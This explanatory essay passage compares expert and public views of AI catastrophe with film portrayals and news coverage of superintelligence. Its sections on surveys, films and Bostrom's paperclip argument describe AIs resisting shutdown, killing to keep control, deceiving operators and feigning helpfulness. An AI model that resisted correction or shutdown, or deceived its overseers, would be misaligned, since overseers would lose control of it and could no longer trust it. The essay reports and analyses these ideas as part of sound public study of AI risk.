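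The public also thought one serious kind of harm was less likely than experts did. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Nobody can yet say who is right, but these results are evidence against the idea that the public simply exaggerates the dangers. The scenarios forecasters mentioned most often were critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. These are less dramatic than an AI that sees humans as a threat, and may come to mind less easily.

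Yet experts are more positive about AI overall. In the spring LEAP round, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected it to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. The gap is larger on work in the Pew surveys that Stanford HAI cites, with 73% of experts and 23% of the public expecting AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Experts seem to expect both larger harms and larger benefits than the public does, which is consistent because a disaster that kills 50 people could occur alongside large benefits for everyone else.

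Brauner and colleagues estimated how strongly people's ratings of AI's risks and benefits predicted their overall opinion of it. Benefits mattered more than risks to both experts and the public, but the same increase in perceived risk lowered the public's overall rating almost twice as much as the experts'. No experiment could show that either weighting is correct, because whether the benefits are worth the danger is a question of values. Experts may also have more to gain, since AI is their profession, while a translator or a lorry driver may expect to be worse off.

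The two groups differ in a similar way on policy. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 41% of the public and 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, while 66% of the public and 41% of researchers supported immediate government regulation of such systems. Some of this gap reflects different beliefs, since the public was also more likely to think that these systems would be especially dangerous. However, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

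### How far experts disagree with each other

All these comparisons use an average or a median for "experts", which hides wide disagreement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. On timing, the median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050 if it comes this century, but *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

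Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out where such differences come from. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Although Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the other saw it as more like an agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

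| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
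| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. These views are compatible, but the overlap means that the 77% includes many people who are not very alarmed. Answers also varied by type of expert. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers gave the statement about turning AI off an average of 1.3, while academics gave it 2.9. A survey's findings about "expert opinion" would therefore depend heavily on which group it mostly recruited.

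Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Each expert also read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. The warnings might have had more effect if a lack of information were the main cause of scepticism, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

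The survey is small, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part. Those with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers. The percentages could therefore be far from the true figures for AI experts in general, but the range of opinion is unlikely to be due to who happened to reply.

This also makes it harder to say which public beliefs are misconceptions. When Field asked experts about common mistakes about catastrophic risk, one described the belief that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies", and another gave the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly". People who imagine a superintelligence resisting its operators may have got the idea from a film, but about half of these experts also expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

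## What fiction shows

Some experts blame films for the public's misconceptions about superintelligence. Finding out whether films change beliefs requires experiments, but viewers can't learn an idea from a film that doesn't contain it. This section therefore compares what the machines in well-known films can do with researchers' definitions of superintelligence.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) and sorted the themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. They and their colleagues based the eight statements in the British "Scary Robots" survey on this scheme.

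| Hope | What AI offers | Matching fear | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer, healthier lives | Inhumanity | People become more machine than human |
| Ease | Freedom from work | Obsolescence | Nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification | Pleasure and perfect company | Alienation | People prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance | Military power | Uprising | The machines turn on their owners |

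Whether a story is hopeful or fearful often depends on who controls the machine. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on four workshops about AI stories, describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

Few of the eight themes require superintelligence. Ordinary automation can put people out of work, and someone can prefer a chatbot's company to a neighbour's even if the chatbot isn't exceptionally intelligent. An uprising doesn't require superior intellect either. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers with no great intellect destroy their masters. Cave and Dihal's scheme covers what people want and fear from intelligent machines in general, so it can't show how writers depict a mind far beyond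 ours.

The scheme also covers only the English-speaking West. Japanese fiction usually gives AI a body too, but according to the Royal Society it more often presents AI as a friend or tool than as a servant or slave. The labels "hope" and "fear" describe themes in the works, not how audiences feel about them. AI becoming "the perfect friend" and smarter weapons are both hopes in the scheme, but in the British survey 30% of people were concerned about the first and only 11% were excited, while 34% were concerned about the second and 17% were excited.

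### Six machines

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship traveling to Jupiter. It converses, plays chess, reads lips and comments on an astronaut's drawings. These abilities are broad, but a good crew could match most of them, so HAL looks more like AGI than superintelligence. The film leaves open whether HAL has feelings. HAL has no body apart from the ship and its red camera eyes, though an early draft of the story featured a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates. Engineers in Illinois built HAL, and the story involves no intelligence explosion. When two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL, it kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues. The survivor shuts it down by pulling out its modules one at a time.

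In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer in the Rocky Mountains. Colossus immediately detects a Soviet counterpart. The two machines progress from simple multiplication to mathematics that no human can follow, then merge and take over the world. Colossus has no body, only a synthetic voice, and the plot would work just as well if it felt nothing. It shows no hatred of people. Its makers wanted it to prevent war, and it concludes that it must rule people to do so. It detonates two missiles, killing thousands, to discourage interference. The engineers try to overload the machine and secretly disarm its missiles, but both plans fail, and Colossus is still in charge when the film ends.

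Skynet, the enemy in *The Terminator* (1984), never appears on screen in that film. A soldier from the future describes it as a defence network that became "a new order of intelligence" and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate humanity. The 1991 sequel adds that it became self-aware and that people panicked and tried to switch it off. The range of its abilities is hard to judge because audiences only hear about it, but it runs a world war and uses time travel. The human resistance still defeats it by destroying its defence grid, and Sarah Connor uses a hydraulic press to crush the robot it sent to kill her. That robot, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is the film's famous image, but it is only a foot soldier. It is stronger than any person, but nothing in the film suggests that it is better than an expert at science or strategy.

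The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) descend from an AI that people built in the early twenty-first century. After a war, they keep humanity unconscious in a simulated world and draw power from people's bodies. Simulating a world that convinces billions of people is far beyond the ability of any group of human experts. Relying on human bodies for power doesn't fit that level of ability, because machines that good at engineering could presumably have found a better source. The machines have robot bodies outside the simulation and human bodies inside it. One of them, a program called Agent Smith, is conscious and tells a prisoner that he hates the simulation. The hero destroys Smith, but the machines still run the world at the end.

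Samantha, in *Her* (2013), is an operating system that a lonely man buys and falls in love with. She starts out sorting his email, but by the end she is talking to 8,316 people at once and is in love with 641 of them, which makes her something like a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The film treats her as conscious, although she worries that her feelings may be mere programming. She has no body and means no harm. She and the other operating systems keep improving, and they leave once human conversation has become painfully slow for them.

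In the comedy *Superintelligence* (2020), released the year searches for the word peaked, an AI that has become sentient gives itself three days to decide whether to save, enslave or destroy humanity. It studies a very average woman in Seattle, speaking to her through her television, phone and rice cooker in the voice of the comedian James Corden. It can wipe out her student debt and put ten million dollars in her account, but it doesn't understand people. When she behaves more selflessly than it expected, it calls off the destruction. This is the only one of the six films named after superintelligence, but its AI arguably doesn't meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which includes social skills.

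| Film | Far better than experts at nearly everything? | Conscious? | Body | Hostile? | Can people beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | No | Left open | A spaceship | Kills to protect its mission | Yes |
| *Colossus* | Probably | The plot doesn't depend on it | None | Kills to keep control | No |
| *The Terminator* | Implied | Yes, in the sequel | Robot soldiers | Yes | Yes |
| *The Matrix* | Probably | Yes | Robots and simulated people | Yes | Only in part |
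| *Her* | Probably | Yes | None | No | They never fight |
| *Superintelligence* | Not at understanding people | Yes | None | Undecided | No, it relents |

None of these films makes clear whom its machine outperforms or by how much, so viewers have to judge from what the machine does. Researchers at least try to specify both in their definitions. Most of the films make the machine conscious, which those definitions don't require.

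Humanoid bodies are less common in the six films than complaints about killer robots would suggest. Only *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have them, and in both the body belongs to an agent of a larger system. Yet the Royal Society finds a strong tendency to give fictional AI a human form. Both can be true because many fictional robots are not meant to be far cleverer than people. C-3PO in *Star Wars* has a human shape that suits his work as a translator and diplomat. A machine that runs a nuclear arsenal has less need for a human body. Six films are too few to prove much, but people who describe AI as robots may be drawing on different stories from those about superintelligence.

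Audience size also matters. *Colossus*, which comes closer to Bostrom's definition than most of the others, had taken only about $309,000 in American cinemas by October 1970, while *The Matrix* took $473 million worldwide. Neither film came up when Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend. The few who named a particular film or series most often chose *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (six people), followed by *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* (two each). *A.I.* may have come first more because of its title than its influence, since the question also contained the words "artificial intelligence".

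### Why drama adds feelings and enemies

Fictional machines are human-like partly because of a failure of imagination. The Royal Society suggests that people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, and so give gods, angels and machines a human shape. Film-makers also have practical reasons, since they need something to film and an actor can show emotion. HAL conveys emotion through voice alone, pleading as the astronaut removes its modules. The scene would be much less disturbing if the audience were sure that HAL was not conscious.

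Stories also need conflict. As the Royal Society points out, a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. A machine that cured several diseases, answered some questions about physics and let its operators switch it off could meet most of the definitions of superintelligence, but a thriller about it would have too little conflict. Writers can create conflict by giving the machine a motive of its own, and a grudge makes that conflict easy to follow.

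An enemy also has to be able to lose, and this requirement is the hardest to reconcile with the expert definitions. A lone hero could not expect to outwit a machine that met Genewein and colleagues' standard, so writers tend to give the machine a weakness, such as HAL's removable modules or Skynet's central defence grid. *Colossus* and *Her* don't need one, because people lose in the first and nobody fights in the second. Someone who has seen many films where the machine has a weakness might conclude that a superintelligence is dangerous but that a brave person can beat it by finding the off switch.

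Film financing discourages variety. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that studios approve films on the basis of earlier ones because "originality cannot be economically modelled". Novelists don't need a studio or actors, and some have been more original. The Royal Society considers Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about a society run by benevolent AIs called Minds, the most sustained fictional treatment of government by AI.

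Readers can also mistake plot devices for real engineering principles. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, such as the rule that a robot may not harm a human, appear in a US Navy report. Dihal calls this "slightly terrifying" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, because the Laws are "a storytelling device". Many of Asimov's plots depend on the Laws leading to results nobody wanted, so the stories are better evidence against relying on a few simple rules than for it.

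### Harm without hatred

Researchers who worry about superintelligence don't usually expect it to hate anyone. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even with no feelings about people, it would, if it were capable enough, turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including the things people need to live. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't make paperclips while it was off.

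Two of the six films contain a version of this argument. Colossus pursues the goal its makers gave it more thoroughly than they wanted. The other film leaves it unclear why HAL attacks the crew, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains it. HAL is supposed to report information accurately, but it has secret orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts. If they were dead, it would no longer have to lie to them. A viewer could learn from either story that badly chosen instructions are dangerous, or could just remember an evil computer.

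*The Terminator* can lead people to believe, as many experts do, that an advanced AI would resist being switched off, but for a different reason. That reason affects what would reassure them. Someone who thinks the danger comes from hatred may relax when a machine is polite and helpful. In Bostrom's argument, such behaviour is not reassuring, because the paperclip machine could be polite and helpful for as long as that helped it get more wire.

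*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a paper on using science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, sorts the faults in fictional AIs' decisions and labels 12% of them deceptive. This figure is a rough guide at best, partly because one example is a military AI that misleads the enemy, which its own side would probably want it to do. That example comes from *The Age of AI*, a non-fiction book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, so the collection isn't purely science fiction either. In another entry, an AI that designs its successors puts processing power ahead of safety, and *SciFi-Benchmark* describes this decision as showing a "lack of empathy". Bostrom could describe the same behaviour, without referring to emotion, as the pursuit of a goal that left out safety.

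### Novelists and researchers

The chain of ever better machines appeared in fiction before Good wrote about it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, describes John W. Campbell's 1935 story *The Machine*, in which a human-like people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and set it to make better versions of itself. The people come to depend on the machine and lose their intelligence, civility and ability to look after themselves, an ending closer to what Cave and Dihal call obsolescence than to an uprising.

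Good remarked in his 1965 paper that people outside science fiction seldom discussed whether an ultraintelligent machine would let its makers control it, and that the genre is sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, as did Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT. The film's computer, HAL, was not an especially wild forecast for its time. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985, seven years before HAL is activated in the story.

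Ideas also passed from a novelist to researchers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. The essay draws on Good's argument and predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Nobody had done so by 2023, though Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived after 2030. He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem early because, when they tried to imagine the future in detail as their job required, they could not see past the point where minds greater than their own took over. If he was right, the six films' weaknesses are partly unavoidable, since no screenwriter can work out what a superintelligence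 would do.

Researchers have used films to get attention, too. In 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out, Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, used a newspaper article tied to the film *Transcendence* to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) looked at how research on human-computer interaction (HCI) cites science fiction. Of 52 relevant publications, 10 referred to it when discussing robots, AI and related subjects. In one publication the paper quotes, most participants described watching science fiction films when asked for their impressions of "AI". Few people mentioned fiction in the British survey, but it asked for a description, which probably brings films to mind less than asking for impressions does.

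Beth Singler, who made a documentary about whether robots should feel pain, argues in the University of Cambridge article that most AI stories are by and for young white men, and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". The careers of Good and Vinge make it plausible that fiction has some influence. The size of its effect on the technology is much harder to establish, because a researcher who loved *2001* as a child might have gone into computing anyway.

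### Whether superintelligence is itself science fiction

Some critics conclude that the experts' concept of superintelligence is fiction as well. City A.M.'s *Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion piece, calls Bostrom's paperclip example absurd and traces it to Goethe's 1797 poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. It also says Bostrom believes that intelligent machines "will be hostile to us".

The comparison with Goethe is a good one, but it is evidence against the charge of hostility. In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the spell to stop it. When he chops it in two, both halves carry on and the house floods twice as fast. The broom causes the flood by doing what he asked, without any hostility, and the paperclip example was meant to convey the same worry.

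Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true, which weakens the larger objection that ideas from stories have no place in serious debate. Jules Verne sent travellers to the Moon in an 1865 novel, a century before Apollo. He was right that people could get there, though wrong that a cannon could launch them. In its 2018 report, the Royal Society complained that stories about AI often dwell on matters "decades if not centuries away". Machines that could discuss almost any subject existed only in fiction then, but people now use them every day. City A.M. also argued that there was "no hint as yet" of human-like general intelligence, a claim that today's general-purpose models make much harder to defend.

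A more careful critic could still object that researchers and the public grew up on the same films. If both groups expect machines to resist their makers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently. This is a fair reason to discount experts' intuitions, particularly when a survey asks for little more than a probability. The objection is weaker against an argument whose steps people can check. Bostrom's paperclip example depends on two claims that someone who had never seen a film could examine: that a capable machine could end up with a badly chosen goal, and that staying switched on would help it achieve that goal.

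## What news coverage says

Critics often accuse journalists, as they do film-makers, of misleading people about AI by sensationalising it. Researchers can test this with content analysis, which means classifying and counting the content of texts, by hand or with software. Many look for frames, the angles that emphasise some features of a subject and leave others out. However, nearly all of this research is about AI in general, and superintelligence is only a small part of AI news.

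### AI news before ChatGPT

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five US newspapers for articles from January 2009 to September 2018 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". They found 2,485 articles and sampled 399, which three graduate students classified by topic, tone, risks and benefits. More than a third of the sampled articles were mainly about business, and about a quarter were mainly about science and technology. Another 34 (9%) were mainly about threats from AI, and 15 (4%) were mainly about science fiction.

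Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (53%) than a risk (48%), and the most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and loss of privacy. The students also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk, and tended to find articles vaguer about threats to human existence than about jobs or privacy. Readers could therefore have picked up the idea that AI might endanger humanity without learning how.

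In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups with similar vocabulary, then named the groups. The articles came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology publications *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, from January 2010 to May 2021. The largest group, with 691 articles, was "Robots in Culture".

This group probably contains many reviews and arts features, since its most typical words include "show", "book", "novel" and "art" as well as "robot". The result therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of AI news was about killer robots, and a separate group on AI weapons had only 110 articles. But it suggests that these outlets often discussed AI and robots together, as a quarter of the British respondents did when they described AI to a friend.

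Nguyen and Hekman also found that coverage became more critical over the decade. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and misinformation. The software searched only for those four risks, so the study can't show how often journalists wrote about human extinction.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. It found the coverage notably cautious, with disappointment in AI more common than grand promises about it. About 90% of the articles were mainly about the present. The most common criticism, which appeared in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's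 existence.

Vicsek and colleagues also report that journalists and their sources almost never used the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". When they did, they usually criticised the terms as unrealistic and a cause of hype.

This caution was not necessarily accurate, and coverage that makes a technology sound too limited can mislead readers too. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, one of the articles reported researchers' view that it was time to lower expectations of AI.

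### AI news after ChatGPT

*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) examined 240 UK news articles about generative AI from March to December 2023. Graves-Sandriman read 20 of them closely, drew up lists of words for each theme, then searched all 240 articles for those words and checked the context of each match. Words that presented the technology as revolutionary appeared in 64% of the articles, and words that presented it as human-like appeared in 15%.

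This "Human-Like" frame comes closest in these studies to counting added traits, but it is not a count of articles that called AI conscious. One example is a report that ChatGPT can answer questions "in a human-like manner", which fairly describes how a chatbot converses. Another is about a Meta assistant that users could interact with "like a person".

The main concerns in the UK articles were misinformation and AI as a threat to humanity's existence, whereas existential threats rarely came up in the three US newspapers in 2021–22. Some of the difference may come from the choice of country, outlets and subject (generative AI rather than AI in general). But coverage probably did change, and Vicsek and colleagues also think that catastrophic predictions became more prominent after ChatGPT's release.

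The largest of the recent studies is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected 31,252 articles about AI from news sites in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, covering January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise any harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. The model identified harms in 12,385 articles, about 40% of the total.

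Among the US articles that reported harms, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31% covered misuse by malicious people, and about 20% covered failures, limitations or safety problems in AI systems. The last category would include a superintelligence that escaped human control, but it would also include a chatbot with unreliable safeguards, so the 20% figure doesn't measure coverage of superintelligence alone. Coverage also varied by country, with social, economic and environmental harm appearing in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones.

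Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning. In coverage of safety problems, right-wing outlets focused on the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or escape control, while left-wing outlets focused on systems that were unreliable or not capable enough. The researchers support this contrast with examples, not counts, so the size of the difference is unclear. Their sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls, including much of the work of large newspapers.

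### Whether the press sensationalises AI

"Sensationalising" can mean giving alarming stories too much space or exaggerating the danger within a story. Content analysis is better at testing for the first, because researchers can count articles. To show that an article exaggerates a danger, they would need to know how great the danger is, and experts disagree about that.

| Study | Outlets | Period | Articles | Threats to humanity |
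|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers | 2009–2018 | 399 | Among the vaguest risks |
| Nguyen and Hekman | Two newspapers and two technology publications | 2010–2021 | 3,098 | Not measured |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers | 2021–2022 | 208 | In a few articles |
| Graves-Sandriman | 35 UK news sources | 2023 | 240 | One of the two main concerns |
| Allaham and colleagues | News sites in six countries | 2022–2024 | 12,385 that reported harms | Not separated from other safety problems |

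The accusation that serious newspapers gave too much space to alarming stories about AI is mostly wrong for the period before ChatGPT, when they wrote much more about business and AI's existing faults than about the end of the world. It is more plausible for 2023, at least in the UK, although journalists had real warnings to report that year, such as the Future of Life Institute's March letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training.

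These studies are much weaker evidence about tabloids. Only 14 of the 2,485 articles that Chuan and colleagues found came from the *New York Post*. They sampled 399 articles in proportion to each newspaper's total, so the sample probably includes about two from the *Post*. Graves-Sandriman's database also contained only text, so a sober article about regulation would have counted as sober even if it ran with a photograph of the Terminator.

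The average tone of AI coverage can also hide how the press covers superintelligence. Suppose a newspaper publishes 200 articles about AI in a year, and four of them are about superintelligence. If all four are alarming, they barely affect the newspaper's average tone, but everything its readers learn from it about superintelligence is alarming. To detect this, researchers would have to separately analyse the articles that use the word "superintelligence". Most of these researchers didn't count the word at all.

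Graves-Sandriman cites a study of UK and US news from 1977 to 2019, in which Sun and colleagues identified a frame they called "superintelligence" that emphasised the positive side of AI. The researchers chose that label, so the articles may not have used the word. Still, the finding suggests that for much of that period the press at least sometimes presented very capable machines as impressive, not only as frightening.

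### How news outlets explain the word

Many outlets covered the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on the same day and had access to its definition of superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Their explanations of the term can therefore be compared fairly.

Most outlets defined superintelligence near the start of their reports in fewer words than the Statement did. O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI ‘superintelligence’*, described AI "designed to surpass humans at many tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used "vastly more capable than humans", and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) used "capable of outsmarting humans". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*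 (2025) described a hypothetical stage of AI that "outperforms the best human minds". A scientist who had signed the Statement used its full definition in an article for Asia Times.

A year later, the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) referred to systems that "far surpass human intelligence".

| Outlet | Breadth | Comparison group | Margin | Added traits |
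|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2025 | "Many tasks" | Humans | Any lead | A threat to humanity |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | Not stated | Humans | "Vastly" | None |
| AFP, 2025 | Not stated | Humans | Any lead | None |
| Semafor, 2025 | Not stated | The best human minds | Any lead | None |
| Asia Times, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | "Significantly" | None |
| Axios, 2026 | Not stated | "Human intelligence" | "Far" | None |

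Journalists most often leave out breadth, which matters most for telling superintelligence apart from existing AI. Today's models already surpass people at many tasks, so they would count as superintelligent under the Associated Press's wording. A chess program can outsmart humans in AFP's sense. Reporters have little room for definitions, but that only partly excuses the omission, since the Statement's definition is nine words long and O'Brien's is seven.

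None of the six explanations includes consciousness, emotion or a robot body. The only added trait is danger, which appears in O'Brien's opening sentence. It describes a call to ban superintelligence "that threatens humanity", which could mean either that all superintelligence threatens humanity or that the signers want to ban only the kind that does.

Explainers in the trade press attach other ideas to superintelligence. Storyboard18's *What is AI Superintelligence and Why are billionaires and biz moguls calling* compares it with "the smartest human on Earth", but also includes self-improvement and runaway growth. It attributes the runaway growth to Bostrom, whose definitions require neither. BGR's *What Is AI Superintelligence?* warns of what could happen if machines "start thinking and take control of systems on their own", as though AI did not yet think and would disobey once it did.

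An explainer can also start with a loose definition and then make it more precise. In *What is AI superintelligence?*, Salim (2024) first calls superintelligence "anything more intelligent than humans", then uses the levels from Morris and colleagues to separate narrow systems from general ones. Someone who read only the first part would miss that distinction.

### Celebrities and wire stories

Coverage of the Statement concentrated on who had signed it. Bloomberg, the Associated Press and Fortune (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*) all named Prince Harry in their headlines. The unusual alliance was part of the news, but this focus meant that readers heard about superintelligence mainly from campaigners who wanted to stop it. Ordinary AI news had relied on very different sources. In the three US newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues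 studied, about three quarters of the articles cited someone from a company, and only eight of the 208 cited an activist.

The pictures also showed people. The Associated Press used a photograph of Harry and Meghan at a mental health gala, and Semafor showed Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon. Fortune instead illustrated Nolan's report with AI apps on a screen, which might suggest that the signers wanted to ban something like ChatGPT.

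The Axios article *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), about the men who run the leading AI companies, is illustrated with the Ten Commandments in binary code on stone slabs. None of these images shows a robot, but they come from only a handful of articles, and robots may well be more common elsewhere.

News sites also changed how certain the danger sounded when they published the same Associated Press story. The Associated Press headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* (2025), doesn't mention any danger. The headline of Fortune's version, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), ends "before it destroys the world". The opening sentence of CBS News' version, *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, is more careful than the original and refers to superintelligence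 that the signers "say could threaten humanity".

The Statement's introduction lists "potential human extinction" last, after concerns about jobs, freedom, control and national security. CBS News' wording is therefore closest to what the signers signed. Fortune's headline clearly exaggerates by presenting a possibility as a prediction, though its article is largely the same as the other outlets'.

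### "Surrendering human free will"

Mills's report appeared on 25 November 2026 under the headline "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". In the opening sentence, Mills makes the narrower claim that a common view at Anthropic is that people should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. In the next sentence, unnamed critics warn of a slippery slope towards losing free will. The headline therefore presents the outcome the critics fear as the subject of the dispute.

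People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees agreed that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. As further evidence, she cited several public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an old company slide that came out during a lawsuit and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

| Amodei's remarks, as Mills reports them | What AI would do | Qualification |
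|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* interview, February 2026 | Take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" | Society needs time to adapt |
| CBS discussion, February 2026 | Operate fully autonomous weapons | May be needed if adversaries deploy them first |
| Comments on research, November 2024 | Lead research projects and give people orders | A prediction about how research could work |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Distribute economic resources | One possible future, perhaps based on human values |

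These remarks support the phrase "some decision-making power", but they don't show that Amodei wants people to give up free will. Mills includes his comment that in "many cases" people will want to keep control, even if AI would decide better. She also reports Anthropic's response that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

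Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that he compared AI government to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently.

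Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a longer version of Axios's own follow-up, includes the CEO's complaint that no careful reader of his work could reasonably reach Axios's conclusion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, an omission that matters most for the remark about distributing resources. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, so distributing resources doesn't fit neatly on the "task" side of his distinction, although describing a possible future is not the same as recommending it.

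Axios stood by the report, and a spokesperson told Castro that it "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. Amodei denied holding the view himself, while Mills's sources described what some Anthropic employees believe, so Axios and Amodei could both be right about part of the dispute. Amodei's post doesn't disprove the sources' account, and readers can't check that account because the sources are unnamed. But Mills also connected the view to "what some have come to see as the worldview" of Amodei, so Amodei had good reason to respond.

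Someone who saw only the headline would reasonably think that some AI leaders openly favour giving up free will. Axios could defend the headline as a summary of what the critics think is at stake, but it does not attribute this view to them. The critics make a serious argument that if people handed over enough decisions, they might lose control of their future without agreeing to it.

Both sides also had commercial reasons to care how readers understood the story. Executives at Meta and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic, had recently spoken in favor of human control. Anthropic had gone public only the week before. In the follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

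Other outlets shortened the claim further. BNN Bloomberg ran an AFP story under the headline *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026), which leaves out both free will and decision-making power. The opening sentence mentions free will, but anyone who reads only the headline could imagine humans surrendering at the end of a war against machines.

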